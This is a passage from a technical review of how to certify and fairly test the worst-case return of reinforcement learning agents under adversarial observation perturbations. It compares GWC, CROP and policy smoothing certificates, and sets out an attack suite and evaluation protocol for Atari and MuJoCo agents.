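| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 97.6% | 1,197 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL (A3C) | 1,037 | 975 | 71.8% | 852 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL (DQN) | 44,495 | 44,445 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

On RoadRunner, the two DQN agents score almost the same under PGD, but under GWC SA-DQN scores 0 and RADIAL scores 45,770. SA-DQN's 0 shows that its 44,300 points under PGD are not guaranteed. It doesn't prove that an attacker can reduce the score to 0, because 40 per cent of the agent's decisions are open and an attacker may be unable to force some of the moves used in GWC. The evidence for RADIAL is better because few of its decisions are open, but its GWC score still depends on a greedy choice at each open decision.

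GWC is least informative for undefended agents, whose limits can be so wide that every move is on the list. GWC then plays the worst-looking move each time, and almost any agent would score badly.

### CROP: searching the tree of possible episodes

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues wrote that a "certified reward" was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments were too complex. Within a year, two groups certified returns, though they used shorter episodes and added noise to the agent's observations.

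Both groups used randomised smoothing, a method from image classification. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to what it observes. An average over many noisy copies can't change abruptly when the image changes slightly, whatever the network. Both groups measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has a length of 0.33.

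Wu and colleagues offer three certificates. The one for single decisions averages the network's Q values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. If all Q values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages after rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1, then no perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

can change the move. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q_1$ = 0.7, $q_2$ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.026. More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the averages closer together. On Freeway, the best setting for RADIAL was σ = 1, with a certified length of about 1.6.

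The second certificate, CROP-LoRE, gives a lower bound on the return. At each state it computes which moves an attacker with a given budget could force, then follows all of them and reports the lowest total reward, much as AWC does. Because it includes every sequence of moves the attacker could force, the bound also holds against attackers that plan. On Freeway, it guarantees that a RADIAL agent scores at least 2 points in 200 steps, at a budget of 1.2 and σ = 0.75.

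Wu and colleagues also ran PGD against the same smoothed agents. Over a wide range of budgets, the score under PGD equalled the certified minimum, so in those runs a planning attacker could not have lowered the score further than this myopic attack did. In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

The search's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and single runs took from a few hours to five days. Wu and colleagues limited it to 200 steps in Atari and to 10 steps in CartPole and a driving task. The guarantee also covers only one starting state in a game without randomness. Kumar, Levine and Feizi added randomness to their Atari games because an agent in a fully predictable game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

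A statistical weakness is easier to repair. The Q values come from random samples, so each state's certificate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Wu and colleagues' formula gives the whole search a 0.95^N probability of being right, where N is the number of states in which the attacker might strike. That probability falls below one-half at N = 14. They reply that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their definition of the attacker lets it perturb every step. A stricter limit on each state's chance of error would solve the problem, and making that chance 10,000 times smaller would only double the safety margin on the Q values.

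The third certificate, CROP-GRe, treats the whole episode as one long input. The tester runs 10,000 episodes with noise but no attacker and sorts the returns. To bound the median return under attack, the tester looks up a lower percentile of that list:

$$p'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.5)-\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With H = 500 steps and a budget of one-twentieth of σ, p′ is 0.13, so the median under attack is at least the 13th percentile without an attack. At one-fifth of σ, p′ is about 4 in a million, and 10,000 episodes are far too few to estimate that percentile.

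The attackers that matter most in a test of robustness are adaptive, meaning that they react to what happened earlier in the episode. Wu and colleagues concede in an appendix that their proof of this third certificate fails against such attackers.

### Why adaptive attackers break the classifier proof

In image classification, the attacker shifts the image by a fixed amount, and the classifier then adds noise. The noisy versions of the clean and altered images follow normal distributions with the same shape but different centres. The proof depends on how much these distributions overlap.

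The classifier proof can fail when all the observations of an episode are joined into one long list of numbers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) show this with a two-step example in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The victim adds noise to its first observation and acts on the result, so its action reveals something about the noise. The attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation, for example pushing up if the first noise was positive and down if it was negative. The second shift now depends on the first noise, so the pair of noisy observations no longer follows a shifted normal distribution, and the overlap used in the classifier proof is incorrect.

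Kumar and colleagues found a way round this:

1. An attacker that randomises can do no better than the best one that doesn't, so the proof only has to cover attackers that follow a fixed rule.
2. Given everything that has happened so far, the remaining noise is still normal and equally spread in all directions. Only the total length of the remaining perturbations matters for the worst case, and not how the attacker divides it between steps.
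3. The proof can therefore move the last perturbation into the step before it, then move both into the step before that, and continue until the whole budget sits in the first observation.

What remains is a single fixed shift, as in the classifier proof. If the smoothed agent reaches some return with probability p when nobody attacks, it reaches that return under any attack with probability at least

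$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where B limits the combined length of all perturbations in the episode. An agent that wins 99 per cent of its games without an attack is certain to win 91 per cent if B equals σ, 63 per cent if B is 2σ and 25 per cent if B is 3σ. Applying this to every possible score gives a lower bound on the expected return.

The result also appears to justify the third CROP certificate. If an attacker has a budget of ε at each of H steps, its perturbations have a combined length of at most ε√H. With B set to that value, the theorem gives the same percentile formula as the certificate and allows the attacker to adapt.

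### Certified and attacked returns for policy smoothing

Policy smoothing takes little computation for the agent, which adds one draw of noise to each observation, but the tester needs 10,000 episodes for a bound with 95 per cent confidence. Kumar and colleagues tested it on CartPole, Mountain Car, 250 steps of Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after the first goal.

On CartPole and the short Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's return under attack. A better attack could only lower the undefended agent's score further, so it can't reverse this ranking, as it could if both agents had been scored only by attacking them.

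When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the scores stayed well above the certified minimum. They say they can't tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack weak. Their attack minimises the victim's Q value and uses its budget only at steps where the drop exceeds a threshold. The attack is well timed but myopic, because the Q value is calculated as if later readings will be accurate. The perturbation is also chosen using the average over 128 noise draws, while the agent acts on one, so it often fails even when well chosen. A trained long-horizon attacker might narrow the gap by lowering the scores.

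The certificate can't be improved without more knowledge of the environment. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which an attacker reduces the victim's reward exactly to the bound. In full Pong, where play continues until one side has 21 goals, the certificate guarantees less than even an undefended agent earns under attack. The guarantee is this weak because the proof, like the SA-PPO theorem, has to assume that one perturbation can spoil all later rewards, whereas in Pong a lost rally barely affects the next.

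The attacker also has one budget shared across all steps, whereas in the standard test it gets its full budget again at every step. On Walker2d, changing all 17 sensor readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps gives a combined change of length 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. For σ to equal a budget B of that size, the agent would have to add noise more than six times as large as the typical variation in its sensor readings, and no walker could balance with that much noise.

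*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of smoothed agent as Kumar and colleagues. They build a lower bound on the agent's mean return from separate bounds on the probability of each score, while the 2023 paper computes the lower bound directly, as an optimisation problem.

The tests of GWC, CROP and policy smoothing don't include Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant, where the choice of attacker changes scores by thousands of points. GWC and CROP choose from a short list of moves, but a robot's torques are continuous. The Advis defence of 2026 uses guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for these robots, and Andam and colleagues contrast it with SA-PPO and RADIAL, whose training objectives leave out the worst-case return. But Advis turns these limits into an estimate using sampled episodes. To keep training stable, it works on short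 stretches of each episode and, in some versions, cuts off extreme weights. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and the published worst-case scores for Advis come from the 2,328 attackers.

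## What a fair worst-case test has to include

On Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the evidence that an agent is robust comes from attacks, because researchers have tested certificates for the whole return only on simpler tasks. A tester therefore has to make the attacks as strong as possible and test every defence in the same way. In the protocol below, items marked "published" have been used or recommended by at least one team, and items marked "inference" follow from the definition of the worst-case return or from weaknesses in published tests.

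| Item | Reason | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same physical budget for every victim | Normalised units can differ between agents | Inference |
| Stated limits on steps attacked and on change between steps | Both affect how much planning matters | Limits published, counting rule inferred |
| Same access to every victim, with a newly trained critic | A victim's own critic can strengthen or weaken an attack | Inference |
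| Attacker training counted in steps | Fragile victims have short episodes | Inference |
| Per-step, value-based, timed and two learned long-horizon attackers | Each can succeed where others fail | Parts published, combination inferred |
| Attackers trained against each finished agent, from a published search space | Good settings don't transfer | Published, Andam and colleagues |
| Several agents per defence | Training results vary | Published, Zhang and colleagues |
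| New attackers for the final score | Selection favours lucky agents | Inference |
| Checks for weak attackers | A high score may reflect a failed search | Mostly inference |
| Clean return and safety violations beside the lowest score | Low return is not the only harm | Published |
| Separate results for adapting agents and for attacks outside ε | They support different claims | Inference |

### What must be equal for every victim

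The same ε can allow different attacks on different victims. In robot tasks, the budget usually applies to normalised observations, and each agent may have its own normalisation. For example, if forward speed had a standard deviation of 2 metres per second during one walker's training and 1 metre per second during a slower walker's, an attacker with ε = 0.05 could falsify the first walker's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second but the second's by only 0.05. The software library of Andam and colleagues applies attacks to the policy network's input and saves each agent's normalisation statistics separately, so its budgets probably differ in this way. A tester can correct for this by converting every budget to a common scale.

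Attackers also have to be allowed to alter the same number of observations, and every altered observation should count towards that limit. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SHIFT that can be limited to a quarter of the steps, chosen when the gap between the highest and lowest Q values is among the largest so far. One version, SHIFT-O, shows the victim the true image between attacks. The other, SHIFT-I, keeps showing generated images so that the false sequence stays consistent, but counts only those it steers towards a harmful action. SHIFT-I can therefore replace every image while being counted as attacking only 25 per cent of the steps.

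A tester may also want to limit how fast the perturbation changes. If $\delta_t=\hat s_t-s_t$, the rule is

$$\|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\|_\infty\le\eta$$

The standard test doesn't limit how much a perturbation can change between steps, so an attacker can push a reading fully up at one step and fully down at the next, which a drifting sensor can't do. If the perturbation is limited to ε = 0.15 and its change per step to η = 0.03, the attacker needs five steps to get from an accurate reading to the maximum perturbation, so it has to start before the critical moment. Its state also has to include the previous perturbation.

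In a fair worst-case test, the attacker knows the victim's weights, its memory, any filter that cleans its observations and, less obviously, its critic. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, train their agents' Q functions with attacks included, and note that this makes attacks based on those Q functions much stronger. The same attack is weaker against an agent with an ordinary Q function. Training a new critic for every victim by the same method, as Robust Sarsa does, removes this difference.

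Attackers also need equal amounts of training data, which the tester should count in steps rather than episodes, as Belaire and colleagues did. A walker that falls after 100 steps gives its attacker a tenth of the data from a full 1,000-step episode.

### A budget shared over the episode

Suppose an agent makes three unrelated decisions, worth 1, 3 and 10 points. One full-size perturbation is enough to make the agent lose the points for a decision. The table compares an attacker that can make a full-size perturbation at every step with one that can make only one in the whole episode.

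| Budget | Score under myopic attack | Score under planning attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh at every step | 0 | 0 |
| One perturbation per episode | 13 | 4 |

Planning gives an attacker no advantage if the budget is renewed for each decision, because the decisions are unrelated and the attacker can spoil all three. When the three decisions share one budget, the myopic attacker uses it all on the first, while the planning attacker saves it for the one worth 10 points.

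Sharing also widens the gap in the earlier two-step example, where one path leads to −20 under attack. If the attacker has only one perturbation, MinQ uses it at the first decision and leaves the victim with 9 points instead of 6. The planning attacker still forces −20, so the gap grows from 26 to 29.

An attacker with a shared budget has to keep track of what remains. If b is the remaining budget, the worst-case value becomes

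$$\underline V(s,b)=\min_{\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\min(\epsilon,b)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V\big(s',b-\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\big)\Big]$$

The last term reflects that a larger perturbation now leaves less budget for later, which MinQ does not account for. Sharing the budget across steps doesn't always make planning more valuable, though. The shared budget has no effect if it is large enough for a full perturbation at every step, and no attacker can do anything if it is zero.

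### The attack suite

The suite should contain at least these attackers, with random noise as a baseline:

- **Per-step:** MinBest or MAD, which are cheap and can beat SA-RL on images.
- **Value-based:** Robust Sarsa, which often beat both planning attackers in the 2026 re-test.
- **Timed:** the strategically timed attack, mainly for tests that limit the number of strikes.
- **Long-horizon:** SA-RL and PA-AD. They search in different ways, so an agent that has learned to resist one may still fail against the other.

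The tester trains the learned attackers against the finished agent, because an agent's weaknesses can change late in its own training. Zhang and colleagues ran Robust Sarsa against a Hopper agent at several stages of ATLA training, and the agent scored 3,181 points after 80 per cent of the training but 2,244 at the end. An attacker trained on the earlier version would have learned to attack a different policy.

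Testers should use the same search space for every defence and publish it. In the 2021 tests, the range of learning rates was centred on the training attacker's learning rate for agents trained with an attacker, and on the agent's own learning rate for other agents. On Hopper, the attackers' policy networks had learning rates from 0.00009 to 0.0009 against SA-PPO and from 0.0009 to 0.009 against ATLA with smoothing, so the two ranges shared only the value 0.0009.

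Andam and colleagues list one grid of attacker settings for all victims. For PA-AD, the grid combines six learning rates for the director's policy, six for its value network, two activation functions, three exploration bonuses and two limits on the size of policy updates. Publishing the grid lets readers check whether the strongest attacker's settings lie at the edge of a range. If they do, the range was probably too narrow.

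### Several agents and a fresh final test

Because training results vary so much, one trained agent is weak evidence about a defence. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting, which is a good standard. With 21 independent agents, the interval from the sixth-lowest to the sixth-highest score contains the true median about 97 per cent of the time. The full range of scores contains it 94 per cent of the time with five agents, but only 75 per cent with three.

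To find the median agent, the tester should run a small version of the whole suite, including both long-horizon attackers, against every agent. The tester then needs to run the full search only against the median agent.

The defences also need equal tuning. Andam and colleagues list 135 combinations of settings for their own Advis defence, but at most 72 for SA-PPO. They also used the same full set of attackers to choose each defence's best configuration and to report its score, which favours agents that scored well by chance. If ten agents were equally robust and each score had a standard error of 100 points, the best score would be about 150 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the agent first, then training new attackers with new random seeds to score it.

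Keeping the lowest score from many attackers biases the result downward. The tester can remove this bias by running the strongest attacker again on new episodes. The final score should be an ordinary mean, not an interquartile mean.

### Signs of a weak attacker

A larger budget can't help the victim, because it includes every perturbation that a smaller budget allows. If the score rises with the budget by more than sampling noise, the attack used at the larger budget was not the strongest one available. Belaire and colleagues used MAD on HalfCheetah to test their A3B agent, which uses one version of the ACoE defence, at several budgets. It scored 4,986 points at 0.15, 5,008 at 0.175, 4,907 at 0.2 and 3,896 at 0.3. The 22-point rise between 0.15 and 0.175 is within the noise. If a rise is larger than the noise, the tester can reuse the attacker from the smaller budget, which the larger budget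 also allows.

A sweep can also show how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. In Andam and colleagues' results for the Robust Sarsa attack on Hopper, Advis leads SA-PPO by 640 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 37 at 0.1.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because either a strong defence or a weak attack could produce it. Sun, Liu and colleagues attacked a Freeway agent protected by DP-DQN, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean up the agent's observations. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 15/255 lowered the agent's score under PA-AD only from 30.8 to 29.0. Increasing the budget to cover the full range of the observation would help, because the attacker could then show the agent the same image at every step. If the agent scores lower with a constant image than under the attack, the attack has failed to find the worst case.

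More attacker training should eventually stop lowering the victim's score. To check this, the tester can save copies of the attacker at several stages of training, as Belaire and colleagues did with PA-AD, and plot the victim's score against each one. If the score is still falling at the end, the attacker needed more training. A level curve can also come from an attacker that never learned anything, so it is good evidence of sufficient training only if the attacker clearly does more damage than random noise.

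The same question applies to the number of attackers. In the earlier example, only one of the ten attackers can break the agent. A random five of them would include that attacker only half the time, so the expected lowest score falls from 2,350 with five attackers to 200 with all ten. If doubling the number of attackers changes the result this much, the search is not finished.

A long-horizon attacker also shouldn't do worse than a myopic one with the same budget and access. If it does, the tester can first train it to imitate the myopic attacker and then continue training it to improve on that attack.

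An undefended agent is a useful control. If an attack does much less damage to it than it did in published tests, as PA-AD did on Ant in the ACoE tests, the tester should find the cause before using the attack on a defended agent.

### Agents that adapt between episodes

The Protected defence doesn't fit this protocol, because it learns during the test which of its policies do well. Belaire and colleagues object to the 800 runs this learning takes. They also write that "a fair comparative methodology is unclear", because the long-horizon attackers learn to attack a fixed victim, while Protected keeps changing.

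There is a good case for the other side too. A warehouse robot that drops a box can try again, and an attacker that repeats the same method gives the robot a chance to learn. Testing Protected without adaptation removes a central part of the defence. The PA-AD scores from Belaire and colleagues show how much the choice matters:

| Task | Protected, no adaptation | Protected, 10 episodes | Protected, fully adapted | A3B, fixed |
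| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 | 4,478 |
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 | 4,931 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 | 3,205 |

Protected scores below A3B on all four tasks without adaptation and above it on all four after ten episodes, although the lead on HalfCheetah is negligible. The score of 2,331 is also one of the likely copying errors in that paper. Ten episodes seem to bring most of the benefit, which weakens the objection about 800 runs, though even one failed episode may be too many for a car.

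If the attacker can also adapt, Protected might lose much of the benefit of adapting. Suppose Protected has two policies, and each scores 1,000 points under an attack designed for it and 5,000 under the other attack. If the attacker always uses the same attack, Protected learns to choose the other policy and its score approaches 5,000. If the attacker knows the current probability of each policy, it can target the more likely one. Protected chooses that policy at least half the time, so its expected score never exceeds 3,000, however long it adapts.

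A tester can report both kinds of result by plotting the return for each episode. The first point is the score that matters to someone who can't tolerate a single failure. The average over the first K episodes includes the return lost while learning, and the final level is the score for someone who can wait. The tester should plot one curve against a fixed attacker and another against an attacker trained over the whole series of episodes. The plot should also include fixed agents, whose expected return against a fixed attacker is a horizontal line. The tester should also state whether the agent would receive reliable rewards in real use, since Protected needs them to update its odds.

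### Are optimal attackers realistic?

Sensor noise doesn't plan, and a real attacker may not have millions of practice steps. Nakanishi and colleagues offer a way to cover the cases between random noise and an optimal attacker. They start with a distribution p of plausible disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, and make the harmful ones more likely:

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\propto p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\Big)$$

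Suppose two readings are equally likely under p and lead to actions worth 10 and 9. The attacker picks the more harmful reading about half the time at α = 100, 73 per cent of the time at α = 1, and almost always at α = 0.1. In practice, it draws 64 readings from p and chooses among them using the same weighting.

Nakanishi and colleagues trained a defence at α = 4 and compared it with a version of the SA-PPO smoothing defence. Their defence did as well or better for α between 4 and 2,048, but worse on Hopper for α of 1 or less. Which defence ranks higher can therefore depend on the severity of the attack, so a tester should report results at several severities. The attack in this comparison uses $Q^\pi$, so it is myopic and can't replace the planning attackers in the suite.

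### Timid agents and unsafe ones

An attacker can't deceive an Ant robot that ignores its sensors and stands still. The simulator gives one point per step for staying upright, so this robot would score about 1,000 points per episode. The ATLA agent in the earlier tests scored 220 under PA-AD. The motionless robot would be better by worst-case return alone, although it is useless for walking.

Reporting the clean return as well exposes this problem. Nakanishi and colleagues go further and tune the smoothing defence until its clean return matches that of their own agent, so that they compare robustness at equal ordinary performance. A tester can also calculate how common attacks would have to be before the more robust agent earns more on average. If agent A has the higher clean return C and agent B has the higher worst-case return W, the break-even share of attacked episodes is

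$$p=\frac{C_A-C_B}{(C_A-C_B)+(W_B-W_A)}$$

Based on the 2026 scores of Andam and colleagues, Advis has a higher average return than SA-PPO when attackers strike in more than 28 per cent of episodes on HalfCheetah, 46 per cent on Walker2d and 68 per cent on Hopper. These figures are rough estimates because they use the lowest observed scores as the worst-case returns. They also don't show which method is better for tasks where one failure is unacceptable, because a method can sometimes fail and still have a high average return.

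Return can also be the wrong measure of harm. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study agents that maximise reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They define an optimal policy as one with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. Any policy with a higher reward must then exceed the limit, so an attacker can make an optimal agent unsafe by raising its reward.

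Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points on a safe route and 12 on a shortcut through a crowd. An attacker that minimises return might make it stop, which earns 0 points and harms nobody. An attacker that maximises return sends it through the crowd, and the danger doesn't show up in the score. Liu, Guo and colleagues propose two attacks, one that maximises reward and one that maximises cost. Both use critics that assume the agent's later readings will be accurate, so a worst-case safety test should also train a long-horizon attacker to maximise the total cost.

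### Attacks outside the ε limit

The usual limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly but forbids it to remove one pedestrian, which means changing a few pixels a great deal. SHIFT can make such changes. It works in four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, to predict the next image from the four before it.
2. During the attack, generate a plausible next image in the same way.
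3. At each step of the generation, use the victim's Q function to steer the image towards one that causes a low-value action.
4. Use a second network, trained on clean images, to correct details that look unrealistic.

SHIFT-O bases its images on the true history, so it might remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene. SHIFT-I bases them on the false history it has already shown, and can make a car act as if it has passed a crossing that is still ahead. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested both against the DP-DQN agent on Freeway. The similarity index in the table is 1 for identical images.

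| Attack | Agent's score | Similarity to the true image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 0.997 |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.589 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 0.990 |

SHIFT-O's images are closer to the true ones than PGD's by this index, yet SHIFT-O does far more damage. Even a rotation by one degree did more damage than PA-AD. These results show that a claim of robustness within ε doesn't cover some plausible attacks, though they don't refute the claim itself.

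SHIFT is also not a worst-case attack. Its Q function does not account for later attacks, and SHIFT-I did more damage when it steered a quarter of the images (a score of 7.4) than when it steered all of them (10.6). An optimal attacker that could steer every image would do at least as much damage as one limited to a quarter. The evidence that SHIFT's images are realistic is partly circular, because one of the measures comes from the same network that corrects the images, so an independent detector would give better evidence.

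The theory also holds without the ε limit. The set of allowed observations B(s) can instead contain rotated images, images that pass a detector, or readings from a robot with one broken sensor. An optimal attacker still exists under the same conditions, and each attack still gives an upper bound. The tester has to define the set in advance and report the results for it separately.

### A cheaper version

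A small team that can't run the full search could start with the untrained attacks, then run 56 random configurations of Robust Sarsa and 30 each of SA-RL and PA-AD. These 116 trained attackers are 5 per cent of the number Andam and colleagues used. At the same average time per attacker, they would take about 70 CPU-hours per agent, or just over an hour on a 64-core machine. Starting with the attacks that need the least computation saves more time, because the tester can stop as soon as one pushes the agent below a failure threshold set in advance.

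A failure in the low-compute test is as conclusive as one in the full test, but a high score is much less informative. If 30 random PA-AD configurations all fail to break an agent, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in ten configurations in that search space would succeed. For SA-RL, the share of configurations that succeed can be far smaller than one in ten.

The smaller search therefore can't show that an agent is robust within the budget, or that the agent's lowest score is close to its worst-case return. A tester also can't use it to rank two agents that both survive, since it may have come closer to the worst case for one than for the other. The tester can't compare its scores with those from a full search either, because the smaller search will usually make an agent look better. The tester can accurately report that 116 attackers from a published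 search space failed to push the agent below a stated score.
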